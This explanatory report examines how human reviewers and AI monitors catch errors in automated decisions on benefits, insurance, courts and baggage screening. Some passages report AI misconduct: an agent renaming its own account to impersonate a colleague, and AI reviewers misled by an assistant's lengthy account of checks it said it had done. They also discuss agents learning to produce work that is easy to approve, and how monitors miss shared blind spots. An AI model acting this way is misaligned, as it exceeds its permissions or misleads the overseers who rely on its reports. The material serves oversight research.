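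In Australia, the warnings did reach people who could have acted on them. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while the two departments were preparing the proposal, and that another had misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The Ombudsman examined the scheme in 2017 after heavy public criticism, and in April concluded that it complied with the law.

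The same year, a tribunal ruled against averaging. The Department of Human Services neither followed the ruling nor appealed it; an appeal would have made the case public, according to The Canberra Times. The scheme continued until shortly after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the method were unlawful. The officials responsible already had the decisive information, so a larger audit would hardly have helped. The right intentions were the most clearly missing of the four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues set out.

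Cigna's patients had little chance of discovering what was wrong, because each saw only one unexpected bill, which looked the same whether a doctor had spent ten minutes on the claim or one second. The speed of the reviews became public only after journalists pieced together company documents. A lawsuit followed in July 2023, alleging that one medical director had rejected 60,000 claims in a single month, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023). An insurer can easily calculate how quickly its doctors sign off claims, so Cigna could have discovered this itself at any time in those ten years if it had considered the speed a problem.

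### What a successful appeal reveals

Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Its insurers often require prior authorisation, which means that they must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) provides the most recent figures that include both the share of refusals appealed and the share overturned:

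| Step | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 52.8 million | |
| Refused in full or in part | 4.1 million | 7.7% of requests |
| Appealed | about 470,000 | 11.5% of refusals |
| Overturned in full or in part | about 380,000 | 80.7% of appeals |

Insurers overturned about four out of five of the refusals that patients appealed, or about 9% of all refusals. Patients did not appeal about 3.6 million refusals, and those cases could be stronger or weaker than the ones they did appeal. Even if insurers decided every appeal correctly, the share of all refusals that were wrong could be from 9% to 98%.

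An overturned refusal may not have been a mistake at the time. According to KFF, the first request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied on appeal. The result also depends on who hears the appeal. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, so the insurer has a reason to look again carefully. Two other kinds of US health insurance, Medicaid managed care and plans sold on the federal marketplace, have no such automatic review. In 2025, large Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of appealed refusals, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in marketplace plans, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). A lower overturn rate could therefore mean better decisions or a less thorough appeal.

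The 67% covers only non-urgent requests to six large insurers, so it is not directly comparable with the previous year's 80.7%. These insurers refused 12% of such requests. The new rules do not require them to publish how many refusals were appealed, so nobody can repeat the calculation for 2025 from these figures.

HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the US health department's inspector general, examined requests to enter a skilled nursing facility. Patients appealed 18% of denials, and insurers overturned 95% of the denials that were appealed. A letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026), mistakenly describes this as 95% of all denials. The correct figure is 17%, because most denials were never appealed. The inspector general was still right to worry about those, since such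 a high overturn rate on appeal is a good reason to check them.

A random sample can give a much better estimate of the error rate than appeals can. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, HHS OIG sampled 250 prior authorisation refusals by 15 large insurers from one week in June 2019. Specialists checked the files, and doctors examined the medical records in some cases. HHS OIG estimated that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's rules. With a sample of that size, the true share was probably between about 9% and 18%. More than 80% of appeals succeeded that year, so using the overturn rate as the error rate would have overstated it about sixfold.

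Patients appealed only 7.5% of refusals in 2019, so appeals can have corrected at most about half of the bad ones, even if every successful appeal corrected a genuine error. Some of the bad refusals in the sample had causes that an insurer could fix. Some insurers had demanded an X-ray before a more advanced scan, although Medicare's rules did not require one, and others had asked for documents when the existing records were sufficient.

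In Michigan, the overturn rate on appeal was much closer to the actual error rate. Judges failed to uphold 92% of the fraud findings that reached them, and the later review reversed 70% of those that nobody had appealed. A manager who saw only appeals would have found Michigan's overturn rate and the earlier one equally alarming. The manager would have had to check unappealed cases to learn that Michigan's rate slightly overstated the errors and the other greatly overstated them.

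The Medicare sample came from outside inspectors rather than the insurers' routine checks. The inspector general notes that insurers found some of their own errors but doesn't say how. Pinterest's daily random sample of posts is closer to routine internal checking and doesn't depend on complaints.

### Errors nobody appeals

Appeals reveal almost no errors in a person's favour. Medicare Advantage insurers approved 48.7 million requests in full in 2024, and none of those patients had a reason to appeal, even if the treatment was useless. Lenders have trouble detecting the opposite error, wrongful refusal, because they see repayment outcomes only for the loans they approve, a problem known as selective labels.

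A Michigan case shows how such an error can eventually surface. A man whose claim ended in October 2013 opened a new one without registering for work, which the rules required. The agency paid him until February 2014 anyway, then accused him of fraud and demanded the money back with penalties. The judge who overturned the accusation noted that failing to register does not improve anyone's chances of getting benefits. If the agency had checked a random sample of payments, as the US food-benefit programme does, it might have found the mistake while the sum was still small.

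On social media, someone who posts hate speech won't complain if it stays up, but its target might. The European Union's Digital Services Act therefore lets people challenge a platform's decision to leave a post up as well as its decision to remove one. They can take the dispute to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe, whose *Transparency Report* (2026) covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to Davies (2026), and found that hate speech had wrongly stayed online in 70% of 1,400 cases. As with insurance appeals, people chose which cases to bring, so the 70% is not the platforms' error rate for hate speech.

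The disputes are also a tiny fraction of the decisions. TikTok alone reported removing 112 million items in the EU, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Automated systems acted on 93.8% of the violating content before any person reviewed it, and TikTok says 97.6% of those decisions proved accurate. If that figure is right, its systems wrongly removed about 2.5 million items, roughly 100 times the number of disputes that Appeals Centre Europe received about all six platforms in a year.

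According to the European Commission, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. Most benefit agencies and insurers disclose less than this, but the reliability of the platforms' figures depends on how they are calculated. If a platform rechecks a random sample of removals, it can estimate its error rate among removals. If it counts every removal that no user successfully appealed as accurate, it repeats the mistake of judging Medicare Advantage by its appeals. Neither method measures how many forbidden posts the system left up. Estimating that requires a sample of what users see.

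### Medicare's trial of AI-assisted authorisation

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has required prior authorisation for few services. In January 2026, it began a trial called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private contractors use AI and other software to assess requests for selected services, such as skin substitutes for wounds and implants that stimulate nerves. Only a licensed clinician can refuse a request, and the contractors' pay depends partly on how much money they save, according to Particle.news' *Medicare to Test AI-Screened Prior Authorization in Six States Starting in 2026*.

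This design should prevent software from refusing care by itself, as long as the clinicians really review the cases. Early figures from Texas suggest that they do. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports that contractors approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after a physician's review. At those rates, nearly six in ten of the requests that were not approved at first were approved later. Some may have been approved because the requesting doctor sent more evidence, so this does not measure how often the software was wrong. The figures also cover a short period in one state, and they do not show how many of the remaining refusals or initial approvals were justified.

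The harm from delays is easier to see. According to the Office of Sen. Cantwell, the University of Washington's medical system reported that authorisations were taking 15 to 20 days, up from one to three. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that Medicare officials and a contractor attribute the lower initial approval rate to doctors' unfamiliarity with the paperwork. That is plausible, and if it is right, the approval rate should rise as doctors learn, even if the software stays the same.

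Outsiders have again supplied much of the evidence. EFF, a digital rights group, sued for records and published about 1,000 pages of contracts, status reports and complaints from doctors and hospitals. In June 2026, members of Congress wrote that Medicare had not yet released comprehensive data on the trial. A finding by the GAO, Congress's audit office, has also exposed the trial to possible repeal.

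Medicare could estimate the error rate with a study like the inspector general's, using a few hundred refusals and a few hundred approvals chosen at random. It would need that estimate before comparing approval rates over time, because it planned to start exempting doctors with high approval rates in July, according to RISE Health's *New report*. Once those doctors stop sending requests, the overall approval rate will probably fall, even if the software and clinicians stay the same.

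## Can flags or a second AI find the cases worth reviewing?

Flags and AI reviewers can find many ordinary errors with much less effort than people searching unaided. They rarely catch errors that don't look wrong in the data. A team that reviews only flagged cases will never learn of some of these errors, so reviewers also need to check some cases chosen at random.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

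The simplest way to choose cases for review is to use the system's own confidence. Many models attach a confidence score to each answer, and cases that score below a threshold go to a person. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes a common way to set the threshold. The organisation takes past cases whose right answers it knows and finds the lowest threshold at which the cases scoring at or above it meet a target accuracy. Suppose a benefit agency wants 99% accuracy and finds that the lowest threshold that achieves it is 0.92, which 7,000 of 10,000 old claims met. The system then decides new claims that score at least 0.92, and people decide the rest, about 30%.

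An agency with 100,000 claims a day and one reviewer who can handle 300 can't review every claim below the threshold, because there would be 30,000 of them. It has to set the threshold by the reviewer's capacity instead. The reviewer gets the 300 claims the system is least certain about, and the system decides the rest, however accurate its decisions are.

A confidence threshold helps only as much as the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), one language model got 43.9% of the English questions wrong, but only 9.8% of the fifth it was most confident about. In Arabic, it got 57.0% wrong overall and 35.4% of its most confident fifth. The two sets contained different questions, so language may not explain the whole gap. But *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) cites a study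 in which a single threshold accepted English requests more often than requests in other languages. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes earlier research finding that scores can also become unreliable when the kind of question changes. A threshold based on last year's benefit claims may therefore be wrong once the rules change.

A low score also doesn't mean that a person would do better. If an X-ray is so blurred that the system has a 70% chance of being right and a radiologist 65%, sending it to the radiologist wastes time. On another X-ray, the system may have a 90% chance and the radiologist 99%, because the radiologist can ask about the patient's symptoms. A model trained to defer to people estimates both chances and sends a person the cases where the person would help most.

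Training such a model requires cases for which the organisation knows the system's answer, the person's answer and the correct answer. The model must also allow for the reviewers' limits. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats reviewing as a queue, so each extra case delays the others. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) adds that reviewers' accuracy rises with their workload at first, as they learn, and later falls as they tire.

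### When is a check worth the time?

Confidence and deferral scores ignore what an error would cost. Lijo's rule does not. In Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a full check of a document takes 27 minutes and an error that slips through costs 600 minutes to put right. Checking pays if the error rate is above 27/600, or 4.5%. This assumes that the check finds every error. If it finds a share s, the break-even rate is

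time per check / (s × loss per error)

With a catch rate of 70%, it rises to 6.4%.

The same rule can sort decisions into tiers by how much harm an error would do and whether anyone could undo it. The example below uses invented losses and assumes that a check takes 10 minutes and always catches the error.

| Decision | Loss if the error goes through | Checking pays above an error rate of |
|---|---|---|
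| Reminder letter with the wrong date | 20 minutes | 50% |
| Overpayment, recovered the next month | 2 hours | 8.3% |
| Benefit wrongly stopped, restored within a week | 10 hours | 1.7% |
| Benefit wrongly stopped, tenant evicted | 1,000 hours | 0.017% |

If the system makes one error in 1,000 decisions, the agency should check every decision that could lead to an eviction before it takes effect, and use flags and samples to choose which of the others to review. When the agency estimates the loss from an error, it must include the tenant's loss as well as its own. Otherwise it will check too little, like the farmer who would pay for only a fifth of the harm a robot does.

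Mistakes can be hard to undo, especially those made by software agents. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI analyse 95 failed runs by teams of such agents. Restoring an agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Restoring an agent also doesn't undo what it has done outside its own memory. In another run they describe, an agent that was supposed to ask a colleague named Alex Turner a question renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead, and resetting the agent would not have changed the name back.

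### How much should a reviewer check?

Lijo also tested the rule on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked one-page briefs containing nine figures from company accounts. Some briefs had one seeded error. The reviewer could look up the original figures one line at a time. In its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours. The same formula gives the break-even rates in the last column.

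| Lookups allowed | Time | Seeded errors caught | Pays above an error rate of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 minutes | 0% | – |
| 1 | 3 minutes | 32% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 9 minutes | 48% | 3.1% |
| 9 | 27 minutes | 100% | 4.5% |

The first lookup helps the most, because the reviewer often guessed which figure was wrong. By these numbers, the reviewer should look up one line when the error rate is between 1.6% and about 6%, and all nine when it is higher. Each catch rate comes from only 25 faulty briefs, so the exact limits are uncertain. When the reviewer could choose how many lines to look up, it almost always chose none or all of them.

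How much the AI reviewer checked also depended on what it believed about the error rate. In one experiment, 30% of the briefs contained an error. When the reviewer knew this, no wrong figure got through. When its instructions gave the rate as 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. At 3%, a full check isn't worthwhile but a single lookup is, so the reviewer would have checked too little even if the 3% had been correct. A warning to treat the 3% as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

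An organisation can likewise underestimate the error rate if its audits miss errors. If 6% of briefs are wrong and auditors catch 70% of the errors, they will report a rate of 4.2%, and the organisation applying the rule will wrongly conclude that full checks are a waste of time. It can also make the opposite mistake and review work unnecessarily. The AI that drafted Lijo's briefs made no errors of its own in 140 of them, so at these costs a review was unnecessary, but nobody could have known that without checking.

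### Why confidence flags miss blind spots

A threshold that selects low-confidence cases cannot catch errors from a blind spot, because the system gives those decisions high confidence scores. The benefit system described earlier wrongly decides 100 claims a day from people with foreign income. If it ignores that income, it may give those claims a score of 0.99. None of them will then be among the 300 least certain, and a bigger team won't find them either unless it reviews nearly every claim.

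*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) found that a model's confidence reveals little about whether its answer is right when it lacks necessary information. The study gave models questions that depended on a definition they had not received, and tested three signs of doubt, including the model's stated confidence and whether its answer changed when it was asked ten times. For one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, a wrong answer scored higher for doubt than a right one about 62% of the time on each measure, compared with 50% by chance. Once models had the definition, their confidence was a good guide to the remaining errors. So flags work best when the system already has the information it needs.

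Suppose the reviewer of benefit claims instead picks 60 of the 300 daily cases at random. With a catch rate of 70%, the reviewer finds the first foreign-income error after 24 days on average. That is slow, but with flags alone the reviewer would never find it. The agency can then flag every claim with foreign income.

Reviewing random cases also helps check whether the flags are catching errors. A model trained to defer learns from cases that people have reviewed, and if they review only the cases it sends them, its training data contains no evidence about errors in the rest. The agency might see fewer errors among the flagged cases and conclude that the system has improved, when the errors have only shifted to cases nobody reviews.

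### A simulation of errors in food benefits

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households in the United States buy food. From October 2027, states that overpay or underpay by a total of 6% or more of benefits will have to cover part of the programme's cost, which could mean hundreds of millions of dollars a year. States can reduce errors by having experienced staff recheck cases before the money goes out, but staff can't recheck everything.

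*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated three ways of choosing which cases to check. In the first, a statistical model ranks households by risk of error, and staff search the riskiest cases. In the second, an AI reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a payslip. In the third, staff check the AI's flags first and then search the riskiest unflagged cases.

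No AI read any real files. Chohlas-Wood took errors that state auditors had found in a random sample of households and assumed the following:

- The AI flags 80% of the errors that are visible in the file.
- 80% of its flags are right.
- Staff spend 5 minutes on each flag and correct 80% of the real errors flagged.
- Without a flag, staff spend 10 minutes on each part of a file, such as earned income, and have a 50% chance of correcting the errors in it.

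Of the 48 mainland states and Washington, D.C., 27 started at or above 6%. AI flags alone brought 19 of these below 6%, risk scores alone 25, and the combination 26. Where risk scores alone and the combination both brought the rate below 6%, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much staff time as the combination.

The AI failed in eight places because many errors leave no trace in the file. If an applicant doesn't mention a second job, the documents are consistent and the AI has nothing to flag. Suppose a state has an error rate of 11% and only half of its errors, by value, are visible. If the AI flags 80% of the visible errors and staff correct 80% of those, they remove 32% of all errors and the rate falls to about 7.5%. Even if the AI flagged every visible error, the rate would still be 6.6% if staff corrected 80% of them.

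A combined review can catch more errors because staff also search files in which the AI found nothing. They can use the risk model to choose households of a type that often has unreported income, even when nothing in the file looks wrong. In the example, correcting up to half of the invisible errors could lower the rate to about 5%.

Chohlas-Wood's other scenarios support this explanation. When the AI flagged 100% of visible errors instead of 80%, the number of places that reached the target with AI alone rose only from 19 to 21. When it could also see unreported and withheld information, all 27 places reached it. A state that wants to improve such a system should therefore consider giving it employers' wage records before paying for a more capable model.

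Under the combined method, staff checked the flags in a file but did not search the rest of it, so they could miss a larger error in a file with only a minor flag. This helps explain why Washington, D.C., narrowly missed the target. Also searching the unflagged parts of those files brought all 27 places below 6%, usually at a higher cost.

The assumption that 80% of flags are right may be optimistic. Researchers had assumed the same share for the German mastitis alerts, but 39% were right. The simulation didn't vary this number separately, but halving the share of correct flags has nearly the same effect on cost as doubling the time spent on each flag. When each flag took 10 minutes, risk scores alone still cost about four times as much as the combination. The finding that a combination is cheaper therefore looks fairly robust, but the number of states that would escape the penalty depends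 on what a real AI can find.

### Do two models make the same mistakes?

A second AI can check every decision, so it avoids the reviewer's capacity limit. Its value depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose one model is wrong in 10% of cases and a second in 5%. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 10% × 5% = 0.5% of cases. If the second model errs only where the first does, both are wrong in 5%, ten times as many. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this example and give the general formula:

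p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated. Gorbett and his co-authors had 15 models judge whether statements were true, and found an average correlation of about 0.25 between two models' answers. If ρ is 0.25, the two models in the example are both wrong in 2.1% of cases. In a system that makes 100,000 decisions a day, about 2,100 errors would pass both models, compared with 500 if the errors were unrelated.

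Choosing a second model from another company helps less than it seems. When the researchers read the models' judgments from their internal activity instead of their answers, errors were less correlated in pairs from different model families (0.26) than in pairs from the same family (0.36). But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the researchers read the activity another way. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as the difference between the two.

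Adding more models soon stops helping. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors were so correlated that the nine provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar models would have provided more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. People disagreed strongly on a third of the items, so some of these errors are debatable.

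Models also share errors on mathematics problems, which have clearer answers. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% predicted from correlations between pairs of models. Many of these models now have stronger successors, but the errors of better models may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

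Disagreement between models is still useful as a flag. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. On 7.9% of the questions, then, the best model was wrong and another model was right. Sending every disagreement to a person would have exposed more than four-fifths of the best model's errors, though with 15 models the person would also have had to review many correct answers.

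Some errors that two models share can be detected without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge a statement and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If two models accept both statements, both have accepted the false one. Counting these cases gives a minimum for how often the models err together. The count misses cases in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, which is what a shared blind spot would usually look like.

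### What makes a second AI useful?

Even an imperfect second model can help find errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by a different company's model raised this to 56.7%. But two reviews by the other model did almost as well as the mixed pair, so its skill may have mattered more than its independence. A cheaper model from a third company did no better than the original model reviewing its own work. Song could not verify all the records of the original model's reviews.

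New evidence seems to help more than another model. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites an experiment in which several models that voted on the same evidence approved 62.9% of risky proposals. Approvals fell to 22.9% with independent sources of evidence, while using different models reduced them by only 11.3 percentage points. Likewise, the packing house would learn more by cutting fruit open than by adding a second camera.

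In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, something in the agents' own log contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The AI that analysed the runs judged that an independent AI reading the log might have caught many of these errors, but this judgment did not come from a test.

### AI reviewers that reject correct work

An AI reviewer can also overload people by objecting too often. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model that reviewed its own answers found more errors than a reviewer from another model family did, but also rejected 35% of the correct answers. It made 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 2.3 for the other reviewer.

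*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how an AI assistant's account of its own work affects an AI reviewer. Five models judged restaurant recommendations that had to meet several criteria, such as a low price and good service. Half the recommendations broke one criterion, and in those cases the models could always see a customer review that revealed the problem. The researchers varied how much the recommending assistant wrote about its checks, from nothing to a long list of steps it said it had completed.

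Across 4,551 judgments, the reviewers caught at least 99% of the errors whatever account they saw. But the share of correct recommendations they rejected rose from 39% with no account to 60% with a detailed list. They became more inclined to reject, though they could still tell good recommendations from bad as well as before. The effect was strongest in one open model, Qwen3-Next, which rejected 58% of correct recommendations without an account and 96% with the longest one. Two Claude models changed much less.

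At such rates, an AI reviewer would be useless for choosing which of many decisions people should check. If 99,000 of 100,000 daily decisions are correct, wrongly rejecting 39% of them would send people more than 38,000 false alarms a day. Even a 1% rate would produce 990, over three times what one reviewer can handle. People also couldn't always use the AI's confidence to sort the alarms, since Qwen3-Next was as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it correctly accepted one.

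At first the customer reviews did not name the restaurant they described, and the AI reviewers often cited this as their reason for rejecting a recommendation. Adding the name cut Qwen3-Next's rate of wrong rejections from 96% to 65% with the longest account. The experiment used only 19 tasks, and the evidence of an error was always visible, so it did not test whether a long account would help hide a subtler mistake.

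### Helping people review court judgments

AI can also help a person check a case instead of checking it by itself. When a company sues someone over a debt and the person does not respond, a court can grant a default judgment. The Los Angeles Superior Court receives up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases. Its staff have about four minutes to check each request against more than a dozen legal requirements. Only 6% of the people sued respond, so defendants point out few of the errors.

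Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, first audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They sorted the errors by how serious they were and whether the company could have fixed them:

| Type of error | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The court should have refused judgment, for example because the claim was too old | 4% |
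| The court should have reduced the amount | 10% |
| The company should have corrected its papers first | 32% |

They then built an assistant that reads the case files, recommends whether each requirement is met and links each recommendation to the relevant quotation or table. In the experiment, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, with or without the assistant. On average, those who had it were 6.0% more accurate on each requirement and 25.9% faster. The gain was largest where the answer was hard to find in a long file. For the balance owed when the original lender wrote off the debt, accuracy rose from 86% to 95%.

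Students using the assistant caught most of its mistakes and did better on average than the assistant alone, though some accepted wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right. They had time to verify the assistant's answers because checking a highlighted date takes seconds, while finding one in 55 pages takes a while. The long accounts in the restaurant experiment included claims that checks had taken place, but gave the reviewer no similarly quick way to verify them.

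Real court staff might benefit more or less than the students did. The students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, and even without the assistant they rejected more bad cases than the court had. The evidence on serious errors is also limited. Students rejected 9 of 11 cases that the court should have refused when they had the assistant, and 8 of 11 when they didn't.

The assistant also has only what the company filed. If a defendant has already paid and the papers don't mention it, the quotations will support the claim, and a student who checks them all will still approve it. To find such cases, the court would have to pick some judgments at random and contact the defendants who never replied.

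## What keeps review working, and limits harm until an error is found?

An organisation can test its reviewers, protect their judgment and limit their workload. It can also arrange its decisions so that an undiscovered error does less damage. Airports have tried one of these measures, testing reviewers with planted errors, on more than a million X-ray images. Most of the others are supported by reasoning and a few incidents.

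Three works from the summer of 2026 make many of the proposals in this section. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising AI agents wears down the attention and skill that supervision requires, and lists remedies. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), published by the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) sets out which security tasks software may do unattended and what reviewers need for the rest. None of the three tested whether the remedies work, and because Passi co-wrote two of them, agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems.

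### Seeded errors

Many airports use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scans of 1–4% of bags. When a screener reports a threat, the software immediately shows whether it was a projected one, and if so the screener inspects the scan again without it. The airport learns what share of projected threats each screener catches. Screeners also see threats more often, which should counteract the low-prevalence effect.

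*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items in their bags. Screeners caught 79% of the real items. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on projected threats had almost 50% higher odds of catching a real one, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. The projections therefore help identify weaker screeners, but they overstate how well screeners detect real threats, because screeners caught a larger share of the projected ones.

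A screener's score isn't reliable until it covers enough projections. With about 100, reliability was 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching that level took 214 projections on average. The number needed rose over the four years as scores approached the maximum, either because screeners improved or because they had come to recognise the images. Airports can counter this by regularly replacing the easiest images.

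The study had no comparison group without projections, so it cannot show whether projections improve detection. In a laboratory experiment from Buser's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, 71 professional screeners caught more threats when half the images contained one than when one in eight did, but they also raised more false alarms. Seeded errors may therefore make reviewers more willing to object without making them better at distinguishing errors from correct decisions.

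Some seeded test cases are also too easy to spot. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, including some in which a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. The share was 65% when the software projected the threat onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it used a bag. A benefit agency could avoid crude fakes by copying real past errors into other files.

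*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that even with perfect copies, the test covers only the kinds of error that somebody seeded. Ghanem proposes a ratio that can show how much this matters. It divides the share of the machine's own errors that reviewers miss by the share they miss when errors are seeded independently of the machine. If reviewers miss 60% of the machine's errors and 30% of the seeded ones, the ratio is 2, and the seeded test makes them look much better than they are. To calculate the ratio, an organisation needs real errors that it discovered some other way, such as through appeals. It can then give those files, unmarked, to reviewers who have not seen them.

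Seeding takes up review time, and somebody has to make sure that no invented decision reaches a real claimant. Somebody also has to collect the results for them to be useful. In 2016 GAO reported that American airports had not sent complete projection results to the national database, which limited their use for training. Mitchell and colleagues write that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to do well on the test instead of the job.

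An organisation can also test its AI monitors and human reviewers together. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) suggests planting flaws, such as a hidden security hole in a code change, across everything a company's AI agents do, and counting how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers. The count would include flaws that reviewers never saw because no monitor sent them on.

### Working without the machine's answer

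A reviewer who sees the machine's answer first tends to adopt it. Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers record their own decision before the software shows them the machine's. In experiments by Buçinca and colleagues that Ghanem cites, this kind of design made people less likely to rely on AI when they shouldn't. Ghanem treats this as indirect support and considers it an untested hypothesis that reviewers who decide first share fewer of the machine's errors.

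The knee-scan experiment suggests how large the gain could be. The AI was wrong in 9% of readings, and clinicians working alone were also wrong in 23% of those, or about 2% of all readings. The clinicians and the AI disagreed on about 18% of readings, and the AI was wrong in roughly four out of ten of those cases. A hospital that recorded the clinician's diagnosis first could send only the disagreements to a second clinician, but it would still miss the 2% of readings in which both were wrong.

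When a reviewer does the whole task independently and compares the result with the AI's, the hospital or court loses most of the time the AI would have saved. This method also suits yes-or-no decisions much better than long computer programs, which a reviewer can't write independently just to check the agent's version. For such work, Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking the reviewer questions at important moments, such as "what evidence would change your mind?", but a tired reviewer could answer these without thinking.

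Regular practice without the machine is meant to prevent the loss of skill Bainbridge warned about. Mitchell and colleagues want reviewers to do the underlying task unaided at regular intervals, and Ghanem would measure how many seeded faults they catch on their own. The studies they cite show that people can lose skills when they rely on automation, but not how much practice would prevent it. Practice on ordinary cases may also do little to prepare reviewers for unusual ones. Half a day every two weeks would take 5% of a reviewer's time. An audit in which reviewers decide each case before seeing the machine's answer would provide some practice without taking extra time.

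### Limits on time and volume

European airports limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection, but studies by Buser and colleagues suggest that pace matters more than session length. In the laboratory, professional screeners kept up their performance for an hour without a break, though they reported more distress than those who took breaks. The researchers then let 22 screeners at an airport work for up to an hour at a time over four months. Their hit rate declined during a session only when they inspected many images per minute. But they were free to stop when they felt tired, and stopped after 35 minutes on average, so the result doesn't show that everyone can work for an hour.

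Too many cases can also discourage reviewers. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses.

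A reviewer who takes two minutes per case instead of 72 seconds reviews 180 cases a day instead of 300. The slower reviewer catches more errors in a day only if the catch rate rises by more than two-thirds, for instance from 40% to above 67%. An organisation can test this with seeded errors before it changes the quota. Hurried approvals may do further harm if a developer trains an agent on them, because the agent could learn to produce work that is easy to approve. Mitchell and colleagues consider this a risk but have not measured it.

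### Signs that review still works

Ghanem lists seven conditions for effective review and a way to check each one:

| Condition | What it requires | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Reviewers can do the task unaided | Share of seeded faults they catch unaided |
| Time | Reviewers have as long as a competent person needs | Median review time compared with the time available; length of the queue |
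| Information | Reviewers can see the evidence, its origin and the machine's uncertainty | Missing fields in decision records |
| Judgment before verdict | Reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer | Share of decisions with an earlier judgment on record; rate of disagreement |
| Vigilance | Reviewers encounter seeded faults and varying reliability | Seeded-fault catch rate over time; overrides compared with the machine's error rate |
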